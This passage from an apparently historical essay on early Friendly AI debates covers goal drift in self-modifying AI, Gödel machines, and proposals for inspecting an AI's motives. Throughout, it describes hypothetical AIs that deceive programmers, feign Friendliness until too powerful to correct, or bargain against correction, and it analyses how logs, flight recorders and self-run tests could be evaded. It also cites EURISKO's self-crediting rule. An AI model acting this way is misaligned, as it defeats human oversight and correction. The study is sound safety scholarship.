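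He compared the earliest stage to an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what the program does. A compiler soon runs out of changes to make, and making them does not turn it into a better compiler. He then traced the AI's development along four scales: how well it understands code, how far one improvement leads to another, how much of the work it does compared with its programmers, and how intelligent it is overall. Partway up the scale of understanding, the AI would see that two differently written data structures serve the same purpose. At the top, it could connect its idea of intelligence to particular pieces of its source code and invent new ones.

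In Yudkowsky's account, the programmers would dominate early development. Progress would depend almost entirely on their creativity even after the AI had taken over a good share of the work, and at the last stage on his list they would still do the same kind of work better than the AI. He left the later stages off the list, remarking that the field treated the subject as taboo, though he went on to discuss them.

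Once the AI improves a component, that component is no longer solely the programmers' work. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation". If the AI later becomes more intelligent for any reason, it may return to the component and improve it again. The effect is small while the AI has rewritten only a few parts, but could become large once it has rewritten most of them. Human culture has grown quickly because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed much the same. A seed AI's ability to learn would improve as well. Yudkowsky therefore thought the history of culture was a poor guide to the pace of a seed AI's improvement, which could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

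Yudkowsky also expected the AI's abilities to be uneven. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have no sense organ for code. An AI with a sensory modality for code might program better than people before it matched them in general intelligence. It could then make deep changes to itself while its understanding of people, and so of Friendliness, was still poor. Yudkowsky admitted he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go, but he saw no reason for it to pause near the human level. Programmers could not count on a long period in which the AI was intelligent enough to discuss its goals and they could still follow its changes.

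### Why Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to last

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that a self-modifying Friendly AI would not want to change its goals. It would predict that adding unFriendly content to its goal system would lead to unFriendly events, and it would judge those events by its current goal.

Yudkowsky did not think programmers could lock an AI's goal in place. An AI that rewrites itself works from a description of its own design. A feature survives only if it appears in that description and the AI sees a reason to keep it, since otherwise the AI may delete it as dead code. If programmers write a routine that makes the AI believe the sky is green whatever its cameras show, a young AI will believe it, but an AI that can examine its own beliefs will eventually notice the anomaly and repair it. Yudkowsky expected the same to happen to any prohibition that the AI did not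 itself endorse.

If the AI does endorse a feature, its ability to rewrite itself works in the programmers' favour. In Yudkowsky's example, someone replaces a fast sorting routine with a slow one and erases the AI's memory of the fast one. The AI eventually notices the slowness and writes a fast routine again. He hoped that Friendliness would recover from damage in the same way. An AI that understood why it had a safeguard would reinvent it if someone deleted it.

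Checking a revision for Friendliness is harder than checking a sorting routine for speed. An AI can time the routine with a clock, whatever it believes about sorting, but it has to judge Friendliness by its current idea of what is Friendly, which may itself be wrong. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat that idea as an estimate and keep correcting it with evidence from people. He listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the subgoals designers should avoid. He conceded that the AI must start with some correct Friendliness content, since otherwise it would have nothing to guide its search for the rest.

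Yudkowsky also considered how habits might distort a goal. In his example, a programmer asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One evening he asks at 7:13, and the AI, which is used to starting with "six", answers "Six-thirteen". Yudkowsky argued that an AI would see such habits as mistakes and guard against them, and that many harmless cases would turn up before a dangerous one.

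Yudkowsky's greater fear in these years was that goals would not change enough. In a February 2002 mailing-list post, he wrote that without the extra structure, goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when they were wrong. That December, he applied this to an AI whose goals change in response to outside signals, such as rewards. He thought such a system "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself, because it would then protect its current goals. Another participant welcomed the prospect. He wanted the system locked into its goal if that goal was the happiness of all humans, and he compared the AI to a mother who would never alter her brain to stop loving her children. He also noted that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection.

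### Goertzel's case for drift

Goertzel set out that objection in the March 2002 draft that describes the MaximizeFriendliness node. He imagined an AI that modifies itself with the sincere aim of staying Friendly but makes one small error, which leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point. The AI would then use its damaged judgement to plan its next revision. It could judge each revision to be an improvement, and its goal could still end up far from where it started.

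He thought the goal might drift even if the AI made no errors. A node's meaning in Novamente consists of its relations to other nodes, and a substantial revision would change many of those. For example, the system might reorganise what it knows about harm so that "harm" covers injuries but no longer fear. The MaximizeFriendliness node would keep its name, type and own links, but the system would no longer treat frightening a visitor as a reason against an action. A programmer who compared printouts of the node from before and after the revision would find no difference, so content visibility would have failed even though component visibility remained.

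Goertzel considered giving the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change much, but thought this would be very difficult to achieve. Because every concept depends on the others, keeping one fixed would mean keeping much of the mind fixed, when the purpose of self-modification was to change it. He doubted that even a superhuman Novamente could keep the full meaning of Friendliness constant, though he allowed that it might discover techniques nobody had thought of.

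Goertzel's own remedy was for the AI to keep interacting with Friendly humans. People who deal with each other regularly tend to keep the same definitions of things, which is part of what a culture does. This contact would therefore make the AI more likely to keep a human idea of Friendliness. Goertzel thought it quite possible that nothing else would work, but said he could not show that this would. It seems most likely to work while the AI is still near the human level and routinely learns from people. An AI far beyond that level might spend time with people without adjusting its concepts to theirs.

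In his May 2002 essay, Goertzel wrote that nobody had the science to calculate how likely Yudkowsky's scheme was to go wrong. He supposed that Yudkowsky considered the chance fairly low, but he himself considered it extremely high. He expected abstract values, such as creating new patterns, to survive revision best, followed by the value of human happiness, and then by narrow rules such as being good to humans. He thought that if programmers linked the system's pleasure to its concept of human happiness by hand, later revisions would probably undo the link. But he called all of this speculation, and said that even the abstract values might not last in an AI ten thousand times more intelligent than people.

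### Yudkowsky's replies on SL4

Much of this argument took place on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the far future of technology. In early May 2002, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. He wrote that people had made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

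Yudkowsky rejected the comparison to the weather on 3 May because an AI makes choices. He wrote that someone who thinks of a self-improving mind as drifting at random will overlook the forces that make its changes more than random. In his view, the designers of a Friendly AI would have failed if an observer saw only complicated dynamics in the finished system, rather than a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve.

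This is a fair reply to the weather comparison, but it does not answer the argument from March. Goertzel's AI also chooses carefully, but it drifts because it chooses by a standard that an earlier choice has damaged. Yudkowsky was describing how a successful Friendly AI would behave, while Goertzel doubted that anyone could build one that stayed successful.

Three days later, in a second post, *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, Yudkowsky (2002) responded to the claim that abstract values last longer. He argued that goals tend to involve categories of medium abstraction, the most general ones that a person can still picture. One can picture a chair, for example, but not furniture in general. He thought much of Friendliness was at this level, or could become so for an AI. He saw no great difficulty in stabilising the more abstract parts, provided that their categories had known ties to concrete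 ones and that the AI kept getting feedback, "even if it's as simple as the programmer hitting a yes/no button".

This is close to Goertzel's remedy. Both men now relied on people to keep correcting the AI's idea of Friendliness, but they disagreed about how well the corrections would hold between revisions.

### How fast small errors add up

Neither of them put numbers on the problem, but a simple calculation shows what they disagreed about. Suppose each revision loses 1 percent of whatever remains of the goal's original meaning. After 100 revisions, the share left is

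0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent

If the AI or its programmers correct nine errors in ten, each revision loses only 0.1 percent, and the share left is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent

Correction at a constant rate only delays the loss, because the same system will retain just 37 percent of the original meaning after 1,000 revisions. Two other cases are closer to what each man had in mind. In one, the AI becomes more competent with each revision, so each error is 5 percent smaller than the last. In the other, the AI corrects its own errors but gets worse at it as its idea of Friendliness decays. It catches 90 percent of errors at first, but only 45 percent once half the meaning is gone.

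| Assumption | Left after 100 revisions | Left after 1,000 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| Nine errors in ten corrected | 90% | 37% |
| No correction, but errors shrink by 5% each time | 82% | 82% |
| Correction weakens as meaning is lost | 85% | Less than 0.1% |

Yudkowsky expected something like the case in which errors shrink. The total loss then has a limit, and an AI that gets past its early revisions is fairly safe. Goertzel feared the case in which correction weakens. For the first hundred revisions, this case looks much like steady correction, so a programmer who checked only that far might well be reassured.

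Whether an AI's goals survive self-modification depends largely on whether errors shrink faster than revisions accumulate, and on whether the standard for correcting them is outside the part of the system that is drifting. A programmer's memory of what she meant is outside that part, and so is the AI's record of what she said, but the record works as a standard only as long as the AI still interprets it as she would.

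The calculation also assumes that every error moves the goal further from the original. If errors went in random directions, some would cancel out. The calculation treats meaning as a quantity too, although some parts of a goal matter much more than others. An AI could keep 99 percent of what its programmers meant by Friendliness and lose the part about asking for consent.

### Rewriting only on proof

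An AI could avoid accumulating errors if it changed itself only after proving that the change was good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a system in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be ordinary. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own initial program, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for what the machine should maximise.

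The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now will yield higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the program alone would let the search continue and perhaps find something better, so the proof must also show that the rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is the best available given the machine's axioms and resources, not just an improvement on the last version.

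The machine must prove that each change is good according to its utility function before making it, which answers Goertzel's argument about compounding errors. After many rewrites, the people who wrote the first version might not recognise the code, but each change would have come with a proof connecting it to the original utility function.

The machine makes only changes it can prove useful, so it misses some that would help. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and with limited time and memory the machine will also miss proofs that are too long to find. LOGI and Novamente both relied on guesses, rules of thumb and uncertain inference, and it would be hard to prove anything about most useful changes to such a mind. The guarantee is also only as good as the axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom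 states that the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits reads "11". The machine can prove things about those bits, but not whether they stand for anything its designers care about.

### A preserved goal can be the wrong goal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides the work of building a Friendly AI into three problems. Yudkowsky called keeping a well-specified goal constant while the system modifies itself "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought it was harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for the goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species.

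In his examples, an AI does terrible damage by pursuing a goal that never changes. If the goal is reward, which people give by pressing a button when the AI pleases them, the AI may fill the solar system with hardware for storing ever larger reward totals. If its trainers teach it to make humans smile, it may learn a goal that tiny pictures of smiling faces satisfy equally well, and fill the solar system with those. Such an AI could still be dangerous even if a programmer inspected it after a thousand revisions and confirmed that its goal had not changed.

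Yudkowsky considered goal drift a danger. His list of easier ways to destroy humanity included building a self-modifying system that keeps no constant target, such as one based on directed evolution. It also included building a system that improves itself by strict deduction and keeps its goal constant, if its designers do not understand the goal well enough to know what it will do. That description would fit a Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function.

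He proposed that the AI should start by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed, and the procedure could rewrite or replace itself if the wishes required it. When the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI was to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. He had no method for carrying out the extrapolation and expected to replace several of the quantities he used to describe it.

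### Goertzel's later designs

Goertzel kept looking for a way to preserve goals. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008), he used "goal drift" to describe an AI ending up with different goals as an unintended consequence of revising its own code. The post introduces a paper in which he treated self-modification as a mapping applied repeatedly and asked which goals would tend to survive. He now thought that important human goals "might plausibly be preserved", a more hopeful view than he held in 2002. He warned readers not to treat the equations as proof, and said that nobody knew how severe the problem was in practice.

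A commenter on the post doubted that designers should add a separate goal of preserving goals. The commenter argued that an AI will be less helpful if it has to trade helpfulness off against anything else, and that an AI that foresees situations in which it might wrongly abandon its aims can take precautions without a new goal. This supports Yudkowsky's view that protecting a goal should follow from having it.

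In 2014 Goertzel published GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, a framework that engineers could put around many kinds of AGI. One component scores outcomes against the system's original goals. Others search for new programs to run the system and estimate how well each would serve those goals, and the system switches to a new program if that program's estimate is higher. GOLEM needs only a good estimate, whereas a Gödel machine needs a proof, so GOLEM could accept many more changes. In the cautious version, the system cannot rewrite the components that do the scoring and testing. Goertzel argued informally that such a system could become far more intelligent and still either pursue its initial goals or stop acting.

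A programmer would know where to find GOLEM's goals, and would know that the system had not edited them. But this protection relies on a fixed goal, which Yudkowsky had warned about in 2002. If the programmers made a mistake in the scoring component, the system would preserve it. The scoring component also has to recognise things like human happiness while the rest of the system steadily improves its model of the world. Either the component's concepts stay crude or something has to update them, which brings back the risk of drift.

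### What the mathematics established

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would protect their goals, and later researchers tested the argument on mathematical models of agents. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Yudkowsky had said essentially the same thing in 2001, but with less exact conditions.

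*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the condition that the goal must not itself favour self-modification, and points out that common learning methods break these conditions. Some agents learn which actions have led to reward without predicting their consequences, so they never evaluate a future in which their goals are different. Q-learning rates each action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards, so it doesn't account for modifications that would make the agent choose badly. An AI that learns its goal may acquire one that favours self-modification. Yudkowsky deliberately came close to breaking this last condition in his design, because he wanted the AI to welcome corrections.

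Everitt and colleagues also assumed an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. They considered an agent that can earn up to 1 unit of value per step and discounts the future by a factor γ for each step. It may choose any action whose total discounted value is within ε of the best. After t steps, the most it can lose through self-modification is

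ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10 units in total from any point onward. At first it can lose only 0.01 units, but by the 67th step it can lose all 10, because it discounts distant harm so heavily. A modification that will eliminate all earnings starting 66 steps from now reduces the present value by less than 0.01, so an agent with this small tolerance for error may accept it.

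In this model, an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong idea of what humans value does much better than one that chooses imperfectly. With the same numbers, it loses at most 0.2 of the 10 units. The loss does not compound as it does with imperfect choices, because the agent keeps its slightly wrong goal and pursues it consistently. This supports Yudkowsky's picture of a system that chooses to keep its goal, but only for a system that never chooses badly, and no real AI would meet that standard.

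Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case and noted that actual agents might do better. Their model also leaves out two things that mattered in 2002. It treats the goal as a fixed formula, so it cannot represent a goal whose meaning changes with the concepts around it. And it assumes that no human corrects the agent, although Goertzel and Yudkowsky had both counted on people to do that.

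## How programmers planned to check an AI's motives

People could correct an AI whose idea of Friendliness was going wrong only if they noticed the problem. A real program, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, had already shown that noticing could take work. EURISKO scored each of its rules of thumb for worth. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in *Creating Friendly AI*, Lenat recalled that one rule, which the program had written itself, quickly reached nearly the top score of 999. His team read the rule but could not see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, they realised that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

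EURISKO's rules could modify all of its code, including any safeguards, so Lenat's team eventually moved a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would probably work early in an AI's development but not in the long term, because a seed AI would eventually need to improve that system too. He therefore looked for checks that would still work on an AI that could rewrite all of itself.

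### Recording and translating thoughts

LOGI has only one sentence on observing the AI. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers might need to record the AI's thoughts and translate them. They might also have to give it concepts in its own format, since real conversation could come much later. He did not describe the translator, which would have had to find words for concepts the AI had formed by itself.

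A record of the AI's thoughts could have revealed much about its goals. In his September 2000 post, Yudkowsky described a design without low-level goal objects, in which thinking that a goal's value ought to be 37 was equivalent to having a goal with a value of 37. An inspector might have found that thought even though the system contained no list of goals.

### The flight recorder

*Creating Friendly AI* makes a more ambitious proposal, which Yudkowsky called a flight recorder. He expected that a mature AI that stopped being Friendly would probably realise its programmers would now oppose it. It might offer them a bargain, such as letting them store it on disk until it could have a citizen's rights. In the worse case, it would pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful for them to correct. Programmers who examined it before then might find nothing wrong.

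The flight recorder would store every input to the AI, including every change people made to the source code, with timing exact to the computer's clock tick. On fully deterministic hardware, a program that receives the same inputs at the same moments always does the same thing, so a project with this record could run the AI again from the beginning and reconstruct its state at any moment.

A complete rerun could confirm that nothing outside the record had influenced the AI. Yudkowsky considered it more important that investigators could search the AI's past for any moment, however brief, when it decided to hide its intentions. They would have unlimited time and could use tools invented later, so the AI would have had to defeat all future tools as well as the current ones to stay undetected.

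The recorder would have to run from the first instant of the first AI that passed anything on to later ones. In 2001, Yudkowsky was especially concerned about inherited "concepts, memories, neural networks, or other non-human-readable material". In his own design, the AI would have understood its goals through such concepts.

The recorder would preserve this material, but investigators would still need tools to interpret what they had reconstructed. Yudkowsky wrote that they could not fully trust any tool the AI had touched, so people would have to build the tools without its help. He expected seed AI programmers to find this requirement extremely burdensome.

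The recording would also take a lot of work. A project would have to log every data source down to the timing of keystrokes, document a possibly large network of computers well enough to reproduce or simulate it, and write everything to storage that neither the AI nor the staff could alter. A full verification would need as much computing as the AI had used over its whole run. If an AI had run for three years on 1,000 machines, the check would take another three years on the same machines, or one year on 3,000.

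Regular snapshots of the AI would make it faster to reconstruct a single moment, because the rerun could start from the last snapshot before it. With weekly snapshots, the rerun would take at most a week on the original hardware. A project without a recorder could still keep snapshots. They might miss the moment when the AI decided to hide something, but anything hidden in a snapshot would still have to stay hidden when examined with later tools.

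### A readable log

Yudkowsky thought only very large and well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and did not expect the Singularity Institute to have one at the start. His cheaper version, the "poor man's flight recorder", is closer to the suggestion in LOGI. A subsystem would automatically write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a log that the AI could not change. If the AI formed an intention to deceive its programmers, the log would contain that intention before the AI could act on it.

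He gave three conditions for this to work:

- The desire to conceal has to be visible at the level the log records.
- A person using trusted tools has to be able to recognise it in the log.
- The log has to capture it before the AI can plan and carry out the concealment.

Programmers would have had trouble telling whether a real system met these conditions. A log of the AI's thoughts would miss a learned habit that misled the programmers without the AI thinking about it. A summary could also translate an unfamiliar concept as a harmless English word. The AI was supposed to help build the log, so the programmers would have had to finish it while the AI was still Friendly. Yudkowsky himself called the log "better than nothing".

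### A rule against concealment

The AI would need a reason to help with such a log. Yudkowsky proposed teaching it never to try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. He called this an ethical injunction, a rule without exceptions. Such a rule makes sense when the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason.

Invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose the AI gives itself a 2 percent chance of developing a serious fault in its goals, and expects a faulty version to want to hide something half the time. A sound version might also have a good reason to hide something, perhaps because the programmers are about to damage it by mistake, but only one time in a thousand. If a future version wants to hide something, the probability that it is faulty is

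0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

Yudkowsky pointed out that the faulty and sound versions of the AI might justify concealment to themselves in the same way. The AI therefore could not rely on its later self to tell the difference, so it had a reason to help in advance to build a safeguard that its later self could not defeat.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI which had already gone wrong probably would not care about the rule, and that an AI Friendly enough to obey it might well not need it. He valued the rule mainly because it would let people and a still-Friendly AI work together against later failures.

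He also did not want the rule to last forever, since he could imagine wanting a far more intelligent AI to hide some things from him. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably malfunctioned. He suggested exempting an AI whose intelligence was well above human level. He expected the AI to judge this fairly because it would lack the human tendency to overestimate itself. Programmers would thus have lost the AI's promise of openness at about the time they became least able to check the AI themselves.

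### Unity of will

Yudkowsky thought that any safeguard on a self-modifying AI would need the AI's consent. He thought people and the AI could agree on safeguards if both thought about the AI in the third person, and he called this agreement "unity of will". If John tells Sally that his philosophy is "look out for John", she hears advice to look out for herself. But if they are both judging whether a third person is trustworthy, they can expect to roughly agree. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to recommend safeguards if asked about another new, untested AI, and to reach the same conclusion about itself.

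The AI could then accept a safeguard that got in its way. Suppose a safeguard reduces the value a Friendly AI produces by 1 unit but prevents a loss of 1,000 units if the AI becomes unFriendly. The safeguard is worth having if the chance of that happening is above about 0.1 percent.

Yudkowsky hoped the AI would rebuild a safeguard if it were deleted. To do this, the AI would have to know that its programmers observe it, compare its idea of Friendliness with their own better one, and correct the difference. From this it could derive other rules, such as leaving the programmers' editing interface alone. Yudkowsky thought a young AI should go along with its programmers in a conflict, as in the dialogue with Aileen, but only after objecting as strongly as it could.

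To follow the rule against concealment, however, the AI needs to know what its programmers believe about it and what would mislead them. Teaching it to cooperate with inspection would therefore also teach it much of what it would need to deceive them.

### Wisdom tournaments

Yudkowsky also wanted to know how the AI would handle problems its designers had not foreseen. He proposed the wisdom tournament, in which the AI solves a problem and then solves it again under a handicap. For example, it might work out whether it would have failed on a known problem without the safeguard designed for that problem. If so, it has to find an improvement general enough to have worked without advance knowledge of the answer.

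In the hardest tournaments, the AI would face unreliable hardware, false information about ethics, temptations to do harm for a good cause, and an added instinct to kill. An AI that stayed Friendly through all this would give its programmers much better evidence about its motives than one that had only passed easy tests.

Running an altered AI with a killing instinct would also be dangerous, and Yudkowsky thought that confining it in a restricted program would put only one small barrier in its way. He wrote that he was "not quite sure how to get around this problem". His best idea was for a mature AI to imagine the altered version in detail while watching all of its thoughts, and to stop if the altered version began trying to influence the real world. He wanted a first layer of protection that could handle problems twice as bad as expected and a second that could handle problems ten times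 as bad. If the first layer ever failed, he thought the project should give up the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

The AI would run the test, supervise it and report the result, so an AI that was only pretending to be Friendly could report that it had passed.

### Knowing when to look

A self-improving program could also change a great deal while nobody was watching. For primitive systems, Yudkowsky proposed a counter that goes up with every improvement the program makes to itself. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop improving itself once 50,000 have accumulated without a programmer's approval. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. Programmers would reset the count by approving the changes, so they could take a two-week holiday and still recognise the program when they returned.

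The counter would be easy to build, but Yudkowsky noted that it could miss a few very large improvements. A programmer could also approve a day's changes without understanding them.

### How much weight inspection carried

Yudkowsky wrote that a flight recorder would reduce anxiety "out of all proportion to the amount of risk reduction". He still thought it reduced risk enough to be worth the effort for a very well-funded project. For protection, he relied mainly on a goal system that could correct its own errors, so that people would not have to find them all.

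Yudkowsky also expected programmers to see dozens of blatant, catastrophic failures of Friendliness before one that went unnoticed in the source code. If they had never seen an innocent mistake cause such a failure, they could be fairly confident that none had. This reassurance is weaker if the AI hides its failures. He called this the nightmare scenario, in which the programmers miss an error and it appears before the AI can find it in its own code but after the AI has learned to conceal it. Inspection mattered most in this case, and he referred readers to the flight recorder and the cooperative safeguards for help with it.

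Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid" and "mistaken", leaving their meaning to the programmers or the AI. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI projects. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe government workers could look at an AI's design and tell what its morality does or whether it is safe. Yudkowsky also called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete".

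When Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule, Hibbard proposed that powerful learning machines should start with human happiness as their only value. Under the less strict of his two enforcement schemes, inspectors would join the design teams of licensed projects, and the designers would have to convince them that the system complied. The system would recognise happiness using a program trained on faces, voices and body language. Inspectors could have confirmed that this program was there, but would have had trouble seeing what it had learned to count as happiness.

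A supporter of Yudkowsky suggested that wisdom tournaments might meet Hibbard's demand for rigorous standards. Hibbard answered that the tournaments would do so only if they defined precise values for a safe AI. Every check in Yudkowsky's book has the same problem, since even a programmer who could read all of an AI's thoughts would need a standard for judging them.

### Novamente's activity table

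Novamente's designers wrote much less about checking its motives. In March 2002, Goertzel warned about drift in meaning, but he proposed no tool for detecting it. Two months later, he wrote that an AI might delete its programmers' moral rules or reinterpret the words in them (Goertzel, 2002). He concentrated on choosing values that would last and on teaching them.

Besides the later index linking active procedures to goals, Goertzel described another record that an inspector could have used, the SystemActivityTable, which would record which MindAgents had acted on which Atoms and when. A programmer could have looked up which agents had worked on the Friendliness node shortly before the system's behaviour changed. But Goertzel planned the table to find and link Atoms that were useful at the same time, so that the system could allocate its attention better.

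## The argument that designed goals would be visible goals

Flight recorders and readable logs help only if an engineer can recognise a goal when she finds one. Hand-designed architectures seem to promise that she can, by this reasoning:

1. The AI's goals sit in a component that engineers wrote.
2. The component holds them in a form that engineers can read.
3. What it holds drives the AI's behaviour.
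4. All this stays true as the AI learns and rewrites itself.
5. Engineers can judge whether the goals they read are the right ones.

If all five premises are true, engineers can verify an AI's motives before it becomes too powerful to correct.

No author states the whole argument. Its parts come from people who disagreed with one another and were often making a different point. Voss praised documentation and separate modules because they make a system easier to build. Yudkowsky came closest to stating the conclusion at the start of *Creating Friendly AI*, where he imagined a perfect piece of software whose designers would know it was perfectly reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to non-programmers. But he was describing an ideal, and the same book contains some of the best material against the argument.

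### Goals in a component that engineers wrote

The best support for this premise is Yudkowsky's case against evolving an AI. In his example, a project makes many copies of an AI, alters them at random and keeps the ones that win at chess. Suppose the original AI wants to win only because winning lets it reproduce. That reasoning doesn't improve its play, so random changes would gradually remove it and leave only an instinct to win. The AI would also evolve an instinct to protect its pawns, which are often in danger, but not its memory system, which never is. An engineer who opened the original goal component might find that it no longer did anything.

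Yudkowsky thought this crude method might produce a superintelligence if it had enough computing power, perhaps 10²⁵ operations per second. He expected the result to be unFriendly and wrote, "I don't know what it would be."

He also considered a milder method, evolving each component separately and leaving the goal system alone. If another component began to take over the goal system's work, it would probably fail its tests. But he conceded that, given enough time, a complex mutation might bypass the goal system entirely. Most of his argument is about what evolution selects for. He said little about how hard evolved systems are to read, except that they are less modular than human code.

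Building an AI without evolution would not guarantee that it kept the goals its engineers gave it. Yudkowsky wrote that "writing the source code is not thought control". If programmers want a mature AI to crave ice cream, writing the craving into its code would work no better than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream", because the AI would treat both as evidence of what a programmer once thought was a good idea. So an inspector could know who wrote a component without knowing whether the AI still uses it.

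### A form that engineers can read

Both designs store goals explicitly, which supports this premise, but they build those goals from learned concepts, which weakens it. An engineer can learn little from a label such as "human" until she knows what the system does with it.

Yudkowsky distinguished a goal's representation, which is a pattern in the computer's memory, from its content, which is what the pattern is about. He needed the distinction to explain how an AI could have a reason to maintain its own goal system without reasoning in a circle. It also applies to an inspector, who can print the representation but has to work out the content.

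She could do this by finding the concepts the goal uses and testing them on examples. That is a reasonable reply, and the method would probably work for "red", but testing "harm" or "human" this way would be a research project.

### Goals that drive behaviour

People often suggested to Yudkowsky that a subgoal might grow until it took over the AI. He answered that subgoals "do not have independent decisive power". Suppose an AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90 percent chance of serving its parent goal. Raising the stored estimate to 100 percent would win the subgoal more resources, but a higher-level process decides whether to make that change, based only on its effect on the supergoal. That process would detect that the change takes resources from better uses.

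He was also impatient with the claim that unwanted motives would simply "emerge". He thought people used the word to predict anything they liked. He asked for specific scenarios and examined several himself.

**Convergent subgoals** are subgoals that serve many different supergoals, such as becoming more capable. An AI would adopt them even if nobody had written them down. Yudkowsky did not consider them a serious threat to a Friendly AI, because an AI pursues them only when they serve its supergoal. An AI whose supergoal was to end its own existence would not try to survive. But he listed turning human bodies into computing hardware among the subgoals to avoid, since more computing power helps at least a little with almost any open-ended goal. An engineer who read only the supergoal would not see such a plan. To find it, she would have to work out what the supergoal implies, given everything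 the AI believes.

Habits could lead an AI to keep doing something after the reason for it had gone. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to record where each shortcut came from, so that it would drop the shortcut once the reason no longer applied. He was generally optimistic, with one exception. He thought habit could lead to catastrophe if it affected the AI's decisions about changing its own goal system, so he wanted the AI to check every such decision deliberately.

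**Satisfaction** was the worry that an AI might find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. In one version, thoughts about curiosity grow stronger each time they succeed, until they take over the goal system. Yudkowsky found this "almost impossible to visualize", because strength might not be a meaningful property of thoughts outside a neural network. It would have been meaningful in Goertzel's Novamente, where Atoms whose recent processing had proved useful kept their importance longer. Novamente was therefore open to a failure that Yudkowsky had ruled out for his own design.

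An AI could also have the right goal but fail to check its actions against it adequately. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware because it has not looked far enough ahead to notice the people living there. He suggested using easily computed warning signs, such as the number of grams of matter an action would affect, to determine when the AI should think harder.

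Herd, Read and colleagues explain in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that it is hard to guarantee an AI will look ahead, because one that predicts the full consequences of every line of thought may be too slow to compete. They suggest a hybrid that picks its thoughts by what has worked before and uses full prediction only for actions. The AI would then use its stated goal to choose among the actions it considered, but learned habits would largely determine which actions those were.

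Novamente's designers did not expect its stated goals to explain all of its behaviour. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) distinguished a system's implicit goals, meaning what it acts as if it is doing, from its explicit goals, or what it thinks it is doing. He wanted Novamente to notice its implicit goals and record them as explicit ones. An inspector would then have had more goals to read, but each added goal would have been the system's hypothesis about itself. Goertzel said that people recognise such patterns in themselves "sometimes accurately, sometimes erroneously".

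### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued on the SL4 mailing list that nobody could predict an AGI's behavior from a description of its parts. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), he described systems of many simple elements that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, some lock up, and a few produce orderly patterns that mathematicians seem unable to derive from the rules.

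Loosemore's example was Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns such as "gliders", which move across the grid, and "guns", which fire gliders. Loosemore held that no formula could ever derive all the regular patterns from the rules.

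Loosemore thought the same would apply to an AGI. He saw no grounds for assuming that a system would reason by the laws of probability just because its designers had specified parts that did. In a second post, he traced the problem to the machinery that learns concepts and connects them to the world, because the system adapts most there. He concluded that an absolute guarantee of Friendliness was impossible, though he left room for weaker evidence. When he reposted the argument a year later in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), he added that he could not be certain a full AGI would be complex in this sense, but he thought the evidence overwhelmingly suggested it would be.

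If he was right, an engineer could read every part of an AI, including its goals, and still not know what the parts would do together.

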